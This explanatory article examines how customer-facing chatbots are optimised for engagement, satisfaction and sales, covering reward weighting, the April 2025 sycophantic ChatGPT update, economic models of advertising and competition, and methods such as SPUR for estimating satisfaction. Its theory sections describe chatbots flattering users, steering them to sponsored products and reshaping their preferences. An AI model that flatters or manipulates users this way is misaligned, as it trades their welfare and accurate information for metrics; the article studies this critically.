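# Engagement optimisation and persuasion by customer-facing chatbots

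## What customer-facing chatbots are built to achieve

A customer-facing chatbot is a conversational AI system that a business uses to sell to consumers, advise them, serve them or keep them company. The business that deploys the chatbot and sets its instructions is the operator. Often the operator did not make the underlying model. For example, a furniture shop may rent a service chatbot from a software vendor, which builds on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Each of these firms has its own idea of what a successful conversation is.

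Until the early 2020s, most customer-facing chatbots followed scripts that matched a customer's words to a stored answer. Current ones write each reply with a large language model, a program trained on a vast number of examples to continue text. They can recommend, sympathise, haggle and tell stories. Developers can also train them to do more of whatever raises a chosen measure, which depends on what the operator wants.

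### Four kinds of system

The operator of a service bot wants it to resolve a customer's problem cheaply, which mostly means without a human agent. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges operators for its AI agent, Fin, on this basis, at $0.99 per "resolution". A resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped". It is assumed if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more, even if the customer was frustrated and gave up. On the telephone version, which costs $1.99 per resolution, a call also counts if the caller gets one answer and then disconnects for any reason. However, Fin hands over to a human, free of charge, when it detects frustration, and Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

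Shopping and sales assistants are built to produce a purchase, or a step towards one. Intercom's list price for routing a suitable prospect to a sales call or a trial is $9.99, ten times its price for answering a question. Amazon describes its assistant to investors in terms of spending. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in mid-2026 that more than 350 million shoppers had used Alexa for Shopping in twelve months and that American users spend 40% more per order than shoppers who don't use it, CX Dive (2026) reported. Amazon wrote that customers who used Rufus, the assistant's predecessor, were over 60% more likely to buy something on that shopping trip, and according to Modern Retail (2026) the company credited Rufus with helping to drive nearly $12 billion in incremental annualised sales. The two percentages are better evidence of what Amazon wants from the assistant than of what the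 assistant causes, because they compare people who chose to open it with people who did not, and someone who asks detailed questions about dishwashers is probably already closer to buying one.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost anything. Their operators, who are usually also their makers, earn money from subscriptions, advertising or both, so they need people to keep using the product. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects people who find ChatGPT helpful to subscribe. However, a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*,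 concluded that OpenAI had tuned the chatbot to increase interaction.

OpenAI's statement also predates its advertising business, which began in early 2026 and by October covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI describes advertising as one pillar of revenue alongside subscriptions, and promises that ads are labelled, stay separate from the answers and do not influence them. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, advertising changes its incentives somewhat. The system picks each ad based on the current conversation, and most campaigns now bid for clicks or outcomes, so a conversation about which laptop to buy is presumably worth more to OpenAI than one about Roman history.

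Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character to talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Their operators sell subscriptions, and the product is time spent talking. Operators therefore build these apps to sustain the kind of two-hour conversation that would count as a failure for a customer service bot.

The boundary between general assistants and sales assistants is not firm. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* describes a format that OpenAI appears to be trying out, in which clicking an advertisement opens a conversation with the advertiser's agent inside ChatGPT. The user would move from one kind of assistant to the other without leaving the window.

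### How a chatbot is made

Developers begin with a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. It can continue a sentence but has no particular way of dealing with customers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps for ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the model on ideal replies written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them using a set of reward signals, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely.

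Many of these ratings come from a reward model. To build one, developers collect human judgements, typically by asking people which of two replies is better, and train a second model to predict those judgements. That model can then score millions of replies without anyone reading them.

The things OpenAI says it weighs include whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules of conduct, and whether users like them. The weight given to each can determine which replies training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for being liked, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.74. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery although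 no one asked for it. A commercial goal can enter as one more signal or a slightly larger weight. In April 2025, an OpenAI update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

The operator then writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the customer normally never sees. It sets the chatbot's name, tone and rules, and can include a sales target. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed an example about flight booking. Their imaginary company earns a commission on certain airlines, so its system prompt suggests, but does not require, that the model prioritise those airlines' flights. The traveller sees only the recommendation and does not know all the available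 flights. The researchers call the favoured flight a sponsored product, meaning one that the operator is paid or instructed to promote.

A system prompt is also quick to change. When OpenAI decided that its April update had gone wrong, it rewrote the prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the effect. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The last step is the A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to two or more versions of a product. OpenAI runs one with a small number of users once a candidate model has passed its other checks, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A retailer might instead compare sales per visitor, and a companion app the share of users who pay for a second month. Operators tend to release the version that scores best on their chosen measure, so a commercial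 goal can shape a chatbot even if nobody trained or instructed it to pursue that goal. Test results can also outweigh people's doubts. Before the April release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the trial liked it and the company went ahead.

### Engagement, retention, satisfaction and welfare

Engagement is how much people use a system, measured for example by conversation length, messages sent or days active. Retention is the share of users who are still active a set time after first use. User satisfaction is how content a user is with a reply or conversation. Operators learn this from ratings or infer it from behaviour. Long-term welfare is how well a user's life goes over weeks or longer, including their money, relationships, judgement and what they endorse on reflection.

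Software logs engagement and retention automatically. But operators have to ask users whether they are satisfied, or guess, and most of what makes up users' welfare happens outside the chat. Operators therefore optimise proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they want.

Suppose a woman's eighteen-month-old washing machine stops draining, and she opens the chat on the website of the shop that sold it. The filter is blocked, and cleaning it would take ten minutes. The conversation could go in several ways.

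| The chatbot's advice | Engagement | Active a week later? | Satisfaction | Long-term welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the filter, with instructions | Two messages | No, the machine works | Fair: she had to mop the floor | Good: repaired at no cost |
| Replace the machine, after a long and sympathetic talk about models | Thirty messages | No, the new machine works | High: five stars | Poor: £400 spent for nothing |
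| Run the drain cycle again, which does not help | Two messages | Yes, it is still broken | Low | Poor: a week of hand-washing |

An operator who ranked these conversations by engagement, star rating or sales would choose the needless replacement, while one who ranked them by retention after a week would choose the useless advice. Under Intercom's definition, the useless advice can also count as a resolution, as long as the customer does not return to the same conversation to complain.

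The example is contrived. In many ordinary conversations, a quick, correct answer pleases the customer and brings her back the next time something breaks, so all the measures except conversation length improve together. OpenAI relies on this when it treats people's return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is reasonable when someone comes back with a new question but much weaker when they come back because the last answer failed, or out of loneliness or habit, and a count of returning users does not distinguish between these reasons.

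### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what someone believes, wants or chooses. A sales pitch and a doctor's advice to stop smoking both aim to persuade. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, though where it begins is disputed. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons.

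One influential account equates manipulation with covert influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulators influence people in ways their targets are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Radim Belohrad argues instead that the motive is hidden, so the target may notice the attempt but misunderstands what the other party wants. Critics of both versions point out that people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though both are hard to miss.

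A rival account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but this is either too narrow or too broad. Hardly any real tactic works without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do. If the definition instead covers every non-rational influence on a decision, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and a good suit at a job interview.

The accounts classify some sales pitches differently. The shop's chatbot, plainly labelled as a sales assistant, might urge the woman to replace her washing machine by dwelling on how guilty she would feel if it flooded the family downstairs. She can see what the chatbot is doing and why, so on the covert account this is not manipulation. On the loose reading of the rival account it is, because the pitch relies on guilt where it should give reasons. Alternatively, the chatbot could be presented as an impartial adviser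 and give her only true, relevant facts about a new machine, without mentioning that the manufacturer pays the shop for each one sold. She weighs real reasons, so it is hard to say that anything has bypassed her judgement, though a one-sided choice of facts might still count against the pitch. For Belohrad, this second pitch is manipulative because its motive is disguised.

Philosophers had a similar debate about advertising. In the 1980s, Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertising which conveys no information can manipulate people. Robert Arrington thought that advertising very rarely does, and in 1997 Michael Phillips presented a large body of evidence that critics overestimate its power over consumers. The advertisements Phillips considered could not respond to a customer's objections one by one, as a chatbot can, so his findings may not apply to chatbots.

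Neither account depends on whether the purchase was a good one. Hidden influence may save someone money, and an honest pitch may persuade them to buy a machine they did not need. Evidence that a chatbot manipulates its users is therefore not in itself evidence that it harms them, and a chatbot can be bad for its users without manipulating anyone.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have approached these questions through mathematical theory, company training experiments, randomised trials with shoppers, tests of models in invented situations, sales and usage records, and studies of users' wellbeing. Companies hold the most informative data, because they have the logs of real conversations, can assign customers at random to different versions, and can see who cancels months later. Outsiders mostly depend on their cooperation. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, for example, summarises a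 study of 1.58 million ChatGPT messages conducted jointly by OpenAI and a Harvard economist. Amazon could withhold its assistant from a random sample of shoppers to measure how much of the 40% difference in spending the assistant causes, but nobody outside the company can run that test.

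## Why satisfaction and engagement can differ from welfare: theory

Operators learn what users want mostly by observing their behaviour. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people choose what they value, so someone who talks to a chatbot for longer must be getting more out of it. The assumption can fail even when the operator cares only about its users, and commercial interests can widen the gap between engagement and welfare. Whether competition narrows that gap depends on what customers notice and how easily they can leave.

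### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly all the potato chips in front of him. The host refills the bowl to make him happy, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item appeals to it and the user continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

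While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value v from each item. After each item it remains interested with probability q. The time spent on an item would have been worth W elsewhere. A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, the user wants to be there and gains v − W per item. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self may carry on, for p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the phases gives:

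Mean length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Mean net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self foresees all this, and does not open the platform if the net benefit would be negative.

Sessions get longer when q rises, which is good for the user, and also when p rises, which is bad. An operator that sees only the length of sessions cannot tell which has happened. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the "moreishness" of the content. Suppose that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, so that the user always wants two items on average:

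| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

An operator that raised moreishness (p) step by step would see engagement improve until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content differs only in moreishness, the version that maximises session length leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. In a variant where value rises with moreishness, a little moreishness can benefit the user, but the version with the longest sessions still gives them no net benefit.

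They also prove that if the most engaging version is not the best one for the user, then either it is more moreish than the best one, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. A chatbot that spread the instructions for unblocking a washing machine's filter over ten messages would have the same fault, even if the user were not impulsive. But if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best an operator can do for its users.

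The model describes feeds, but a chatbot user has to type something to continue, which gives the reflective self more chances to intervene than a feed does. However, a reply that ends with an intriguing offer probably works a little like autoplay, which the researchers expect to make content more moreish. The model includes no estimate of p for any real chatbot.

### Two designs compared

A simpler calculation shows how a live experiment could choose the worse product. Suppose that after each turn of a conversation the user continues with a fixed probability p. Everyone has a first turn, a fraction p have a second, p² a third and so on, and the sum of this series is 1/(1−p) turns. An operator tests two invented designs:

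| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean session | 10 turns | 2 turns |
| Net value per turn | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Net value per session | −1.0 | +0.6 |

Design A has much longer sessions than design B, but B produces more welfare. The rankings would differ even if A harmed no one: at +0.05 per turn, A would produce 0.5 per session, still less than B.

But design A, as described, makes its users worse off on every visit, and in the full model a user who foresaw this would never start. The design therefore depends on users misjudging it. They might be new to the product, expect to stay for only two minutes, or overlook later consequences, such as lost sleep or a credit card bill.

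Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for an operator to find out what kind of product it has. It can survey users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using. It can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. Finally, it can count how many people come back, because a change that lengthens sessions but drives some users away is a bad sign. All these methods assume that users know, on reflection, what was good for them.

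### When a chatbot changes what its user wants

Reflective preferences can change too, and a chatbot can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The company trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than continually encouraging good habits. It therefore soothes Alice, who ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

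Standard training methods add up a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, where R is fixed. Carroll and colleagues replace R with R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can alter θ. In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a class of simple cases with two possible sets of preferences. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person's preferences if it can keep them more satisfied on average after the change than without it.

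The same incentive applies when an operator trains a customer-facing chatbot on users' reactions, as Chai and Meta have done. A sales chatbot might convince a shopper who would have been happy with a basic washing machine that only the £900 model will do. She buys it and gives the conversation five stars. A service chatbot might convince customers that a three-week wait for an engineer is normal. Surveys can detect the party guest's overeating because the guest regrets it afterwards, but these customers would report no regret.

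Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find fault with all of them. Counting what the person wants at each moment gives the system a reason to convert Bob. Counting what he wants at the end leaves it even freer to do so, because his earlier objections no longer matter. The usual method of training on human ratings resembles this, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or an air of authority may already have swayed them. Counting only initial preferences can lock people into them. A therapy chatbot, for example, would go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user might otherwise have come to question. Using the preferences people would have developed without the AI avoids this, but gives up the chance for the AI to help them develop better ones. The most cautious option permits only actions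 that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing.

None of these choices follows from the mathematics. If the story were about chamber music, which Bob expected to hate and came to love, the numbers could be the same, and many people would say the system had benefited him. Teachers and therapists also influence what people want, and their clients often pay them for it. Distinguishing good influence from bad requires a moral judgement that is not in the data.

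There is also no safe length of time over which to optimise, which complicates proposals to train chatbots on long-term outcomes. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to attempt influence that takes time to work. But it also ignores delayed harms, so it will choose clickbait that gets clicks today and erodes users' trust later. YouTube explored optimising over longer periods partly for this reason.

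These deliberately tiny examples prove that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Advertising and subscriptions

This section has so far assumed that the operator means well, but its source of revenue can give it reasons to want something other than what its users want. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however many messages the customer sends, and each reply costs money to compute, so the operator profits when customers renew but gains little from long sessions themselves. Advertising income grows with the number of ads people see or click on, so it rewards longer conversations. But advertising can also pay for access for people who would never subscribe.

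*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that offers a menu of plans, each with a quality of service, an amount of advertising and a price. OpenAI offered such a menu when it launched ads in ChatGPT, and users could avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day. Consumers in the model differ in how much they value quality, and the company cannot tell them apart. Advertising lowers the quality of the service, for instance by steering a recommendation towards a product that suits the user less well. Better service makes the advertising more valuable, because a more capable assistant can identify more precisely what a user wants.

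If the company can only sell subscriptions, it provides nothing useful to the half of consumers who value quality least. Some of them would pay a little for a basic plan, but a decent one would tempt richer customers to downgrade, and the company would lose more from them than it gained from new subscribers.

Advertising can change this. With the values from one of Ji and colleagues' illustrations, their formulas imply that a quarter of consumers get useful service that they would not get under subscriptions alone. These people and some others on fully ad-supported plans, 42% of consumers in total, are better off than they would be without advertising. Another quarter still get nothing useful. The remaining third, who value quality most, are worse off. They include the 15% who pay for an ad-free plan. Their service is unchanged, but the company can charge them about 5 to 8% more because the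 plans just below theirs have become worse, which makes downgrading less attractive.

Poorer users benefit only if better answers make the ads more valuable. If advertisers pay the same per ad regardless of how good the assistant is, the company shows the lower half of consumers as many ads as it can but gives them no useful service.

For similar reasons, banning ads is not always best for consumers. In an example from the paper, full advertising destroys 90% of the value of the service. Consumers' total benefit is 0.032 with unlimited advertising, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 if a regulator caps advertising at 78% of the maximum. However, in markets where some people still get nothing of use, a cap just below the maximum leaves consumers worse off than no cap, because the company cuts the quality that the ads were paying for.

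All these results assume that consumers know how good each plan is and how much the ads spoil it, and that the company keeps its promises. The model also treats consumers' own valuations as correct. It includes no impulsive self and no changes in preferences, so it leaves out the harms described above.

### Competition and repeat business

An obvious objection is that a business that treats its customers badly will lose them to rivals, so operators that care about next year's revenue have to look after their users.

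*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) formalises the argument. For each question, an AI company decides whether to put an ad in its answer. An ad earns money immediately, while an ad-free answer makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The company does best by showing the ad only when it earns more than the company loses in future business. Competition pushes the company towards fewer ads because unhappy users can switch to a rival. In simulations, a company that began with heavy advertising and later stopped did not catch up with one that had avoided ads from the start. However, the model assumes that ads drive people away. In the model, people who have seen more ads are also more willing to pay to avoid them, which makes some annoyance profitable.

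Competition might help users even if no single company's interests match theirs. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a user who can consult several models, each biased in a different way, may do almost as well as with one perfectly aligned model. The analysis is highly stylised and assumes that every company plays its best strategy in a very complex game. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the idea to many users whose chatbots adapt to them individually. This result requires, roughly, that some weighted combination of the companies' interests matches each user's own.

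That condition can easily fail. If three shops' chatbots each favour a different brand of washing machine, they may correct each other's claims about which brand is best. But all three shops earn money when a customer buys a machine, so none has an interest in telling her to clean the filter on her old machine instead of buying a new one. For that advice, she would have to ask someone with a different interest, such as a repair firm.

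For customers to discipline operators by leaving, they have to notice the harm, connect it with the chatbot and be able to leave cheaply.

Customers notice some failures at once, such as repair advice that leaves the washing machine full of water. They also seem to notice heavy flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make 30 kinds of decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, some after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. When the researchers told it to be even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, which were on average about as sycophantic as the standard chatbot, with no upward trend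 over time.

This is good evidence that customers like flattery only up to a point. But Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide about as much validation as people like, which could still be more than is good for them. The validation did little visible harm in this experiment. Talking to the standard chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although most experts had predicted the reverse. Participants rated the chatbot just after each decision, though, so their ratings could not reflect any harm that takes weeks to appear.

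Users may not notice other harms. The woman who replaces her washing machine because of a blocked filter may never learn that she wasted £400. The version of Alice who has stopped worrying about her diet does not think anything is wrong. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment with 179 people in which users struggled to identify advertisements in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies that contained them.

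Even when people notice a problem, they may not blame the product. Some users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describe ChatGPT's flattery as a deliberate choice to keep people engaged, but others attribute it to the technology or to users themselves, and one expects it to continue. Slow effects on the rest of someone's life are harder to trace. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports one such effect. Someone who experienced it would probably conclude that their friends had become tiresome, and might talk to the chatbot more as a result, in which case the harm would increase retention.

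Most users of general assistants can switch easily, because there are several good alternatives and a chatbot, unlike a social network, remains useful when one's friends use a different one. Leaving is harder when an assistant has accumulated months of personal context, and for someone attached to a companion character, it may feel like a bereavement. Customers of a bank or broadband company cannot choose another service bot without changing companies, so a bot has to be very bad before the operator loses a customer over it.

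Repeat business also depends on what the company sells. A shop that sells only washing machines may not see the same customer again for ten years, so it has little to lose from one bad recommendation. Amazon has more to lose, because a customer who feels cheated over a washing machine can take her weekly orders elsewhere.

Even a user who foresees everything and can leave freely has limited protection. In the Kleinberg model, such a user stays as long as the platform is slightly better than the alternative, so an operator that maximises session length will extend sessions until she is almost indifferent between staying and leaving. Competition can help by improving the alternative. In the example with the table, if a better rival raises the value of her time elsewhere from 1 to 1.5 per item, the longest average session she will accept falls from six items to four.

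## How systems estimate whether a user is satisfied

Language models can now estimate a customer's satisfaction with every conversation, even if the customer never leaves a rating.

### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is an answer to a direct question, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a survey after the chat. It comes from the user, but few users give one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of use of a coding assistant at Google. The 372 developers in their sample used the thumbs buttons in only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns, and in 2% of conversations.

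Implicit signals are things that users do anyway. They are much more plentiful, but each has more than one explanation:

| What the user does | Usual interpretation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the chatbot | The reply helped | The user is being polite |
| Rephrases the request | The reply missed the point | The user has thought of a better question |
| Regenerates the reply | The reply was poor | The user wants several versions to choose from |
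| Keeps talking | The conversation is useful or enjoyable | The problem is still there |
| Leaves | The problem is solved | The user gave up |
| Returns | The chatbot is useful | The last answer failed |

Some companies train on such behaviour without estimating satisfaction. Meta has modelled heart reactions, and the companion-app company Chai has taken labels from conversation length. At Google, however, a long conversation was usually a bad sign. Conversations in which developers expressed negative feelings lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive conversations and four for neutral ones.

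Nam and colleagues measured those feelings by sentiment analysis, in which software classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. Their language model labelled messages positive or negative in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. About seven in eight of these messages were negative, perhaps because a complaint is more likely than praise to produce a better answer. The model's labels matched the researchers' own for 75% of the messages they checked. However, developers' average sentiment in one month only weakly predicted whether they would use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

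Implicit feedback can also reward responses that a chatbot should not have given. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations with chatbots. It distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for missing information. Praise was rare, and in a larger sample some of it went to chatbots that had answered improper requests instead of refusing them. A small language model asked to find the messages that contained feedback found only 36% of them.

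### Customer-service measures

Customer-service departments mostly track a few summary figures. The customer satisfaction score, or CSAT, is typically a rating from 1 to 5. Many operators also report a resolution rate and a containment rate, which is the share of chatbot contacts that never reach human staff.

| Measure | How operators calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CSAT | The average rating, or the share of ratings that are 4 or 5 | Customers who don't rate, and errors they haven't noticed |
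| Resolution rate | The share of conversations that the customer confirms, or the operator assumes, are resolved | Customers who gave up, or who will later find that the answer was wrong |
| Containment rate | The share of contacts that never reach a human | Whether the chatbot helped anyone |

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop's chatbot. Of these, 500 get a good answer from it, 300 reach a human and 200 give up. Fifty people leave ratings: 45 who got a good answer give five stars, and five who gave up give one star. The shop can report containment of 70% and a CSAT of 4.6. If it counts silence as success, it can also report a resolution rate of 70%, although the chatbot helped only half of the customers. Hiding the button for speaking to a person would raise containment further.

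### Rubric-based estimation

A language model can look for more specific evidence than a count of silent departures. An influential early method is SPUR, which Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, developed at Microsoft. It uses OpenAI's model GPT-4 in three steps:

1. **Extraction.** GPT-4 receives conversations that users have marked with a like or dislike button. For each one, it lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The prompt forbids it to speculate beyond the text or to mention the button.
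2. **Summarisation.** GPT-4 condenses the first batch of reasons into a rubric, a list of ten criteria. It then receives that rubric along with the next batch and revises it, and so on until the reasons run out. This produces one rubric for satisfaction and another for dissatisfaction.
3. **Scoring.** For each of the 20 criteria, GPT-4 decides whether a new conversation meets it. If so, it gives a score from 1 to 10 for how much this is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. If not, the score is 0.

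The estimate is the difference between the two totals:

Satisfaction = sum of satisfaction scores − sum of dissatisfaction scores

The satisfaction score can range from −100 to +100. The rubrics for Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant, count thanks, follow-up questions and accepting suggestions without hesitation as signs of satisfaction. They also count sharing personal details and having a long, varied conversation, so the score partly measures engagement. Signs of dissatisfaction include repeating a request, abruptly changing the subject and pointing out an error that the chatbot does not acknowledge.

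Rubrics need to fit the service. For a booking chatbot, GPT-4 produced criteria about confirmed and failed reservations. On three specialised datasets, tailored rubrics like this improved accuracy by 9% to 21% over the Copilot rubrics.

In all of them, the evidence comes from the user's messages. The scoring prompt tells GPT-4 to disregard the chatbot's replies except where it needs them to understand what the user wrote.

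### Scoring one conversation

Take again the woman whose washing machine stops draining after eighteen months. This time the pump has failed, and the shop's guarantee lasts two years. The chatbot wrongly tells her that it lasted one year and offers to send an engineer for £90. Here are the Copilot criteria that apply to her messages, with invented scores:

| The customer's message | Criterion | Score |
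|---|---|---|
| Describes the fault and asks for a repair | Task request | +2 |
| Asks whether the £90 includes parts | Follow-up | +3 |
| Accepts the price and chooses a day | Suggestion acceptance | +7 |
| Thanks the chatbot | Gratitude | +8 |
| Adds that it was very helpful | Positive feedback | +6 |
| (All messages) | No frustration | +5 |
| **Total** | | **+31** |

The conversation meets none of the criteria for dissatisfaction, so it counts as a success. That probably reflects how the customer felt, but she has agreed to pay £90 for a repair that should have been free.

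A customer who knew the terms of the guarantee would have objected, repeated her request and perhaps complained before getting a free repair. She might score 2 for the request, 7 for accepting the visit and 4 for a curt thank-you, then lose 5 for repetition and 6 for negative feedback, for a total of +2. She would be £90 better off than the first customer, but an operator that ranked conversations by this score would think the chatbot had served her much worse.

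A rubric could include a criterion for false information, and the booking chatbot's rubric has one for misleading confirmations. But GPT-4 can apply such a criterion only if the customer discovers the error during the chat or the operator supplies facts to check the chatbot's answers against.

### SPUR's accuracy and its successors

Lin and colleagues used about 400 Copilot conversations to learn SPUR's rubrics, then tested it on about 40,000. It correctly predicted whether users had clicked like or dislike 78.4% of the time. Two of the older methods scored 69.5%, apparently by giving every conversation the same label, and GPT-4 without the learned rubrics scored 76.6%. The rubrics added less than two percentage points, and their main benefit was probably that they provided reasons for each score.

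A score for a whole conversation does not show which reply went wrong. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted SPUR's criteria to single messages to turn complaints into training data. Using these criteria, GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT. It found dissatisfaction in about two and a half times as many conversations as satisfaction. Human annotators gave the same label to 83% of the messages GPT-4 marked as dissatisfied, but GPT-4 missed more than half of the messages they marked that way. The task is also hard for people, as the annotators agreed only moderately with each other about dissatisfaction.

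*LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) also uses readable criteria, but does the final scoring with a simple statistical classifier instead of a large language model. In its method, PRAISE, a language model proposes criteria, such as "user declines with 'No'", and writes example sentences for each. Software measures how closely a real message resembles the examples, and the classifier uses these similarities to estimate whether the user is satisfied. PRAISE carries criteria that improve accuracy into the next round.

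PRAISE did much better than SPUR on three sets of conversations about bookings, information requests and films, but the test put SPUR at a disadvantage. PRAISE scored 57, 63 and 64 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while SPUR scored 36, 32 and 42. SPUR classifies whole conversations as satisfied or dissatisfied, but here it had to classify single messages and recognise neutral ones. In Lin and colleagues' own test on whole conversations from the same three sources, SPUR scored 63, 75 and 70, though they calculated F1 somewhat differently. SPUR seems reasonably accurate on whole conversations but poor on single messages.

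*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at Alibaba, that rates conversations using a language model's internal numbers instead of a written verdict. The system runs the model on each conversation twice, once followed by a positive prompt and once by a negative one, and subtracts one set of numbers from the other. The topic affects both sets equally and should cancel out, leaving mostly information about quality. A regression fitted to 700 conversations that experts had scored converts the difference into a rating from 1 to 5.

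BoRP's agreement with the experts was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for a larger model that wrote out its scores. A smaller version of BoRP matched the 0.73 and cost about $4 per 100,000 conversations, while the larger model cost $124. At that price, an operator can score all its conversations and compare two versions of a chatbot within days, without waiting to see which customers come back.

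But the experts worked from a rubric that a language model had helped to write, and agreed with each other almost perfectly. The result shows that BoRP can reproduce expert scoring cheaply, but not whether the users would have given the same scores.

### Agreement with users' own ratings

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of estimating satisfaction on 6,474 chatbot replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 while planning meals, gifts, trips or a course of study. SPUR-style scoring had a correlation of only 0.13 with these ratings. The best of the other methods that used no information about the individual user reached 0.21.

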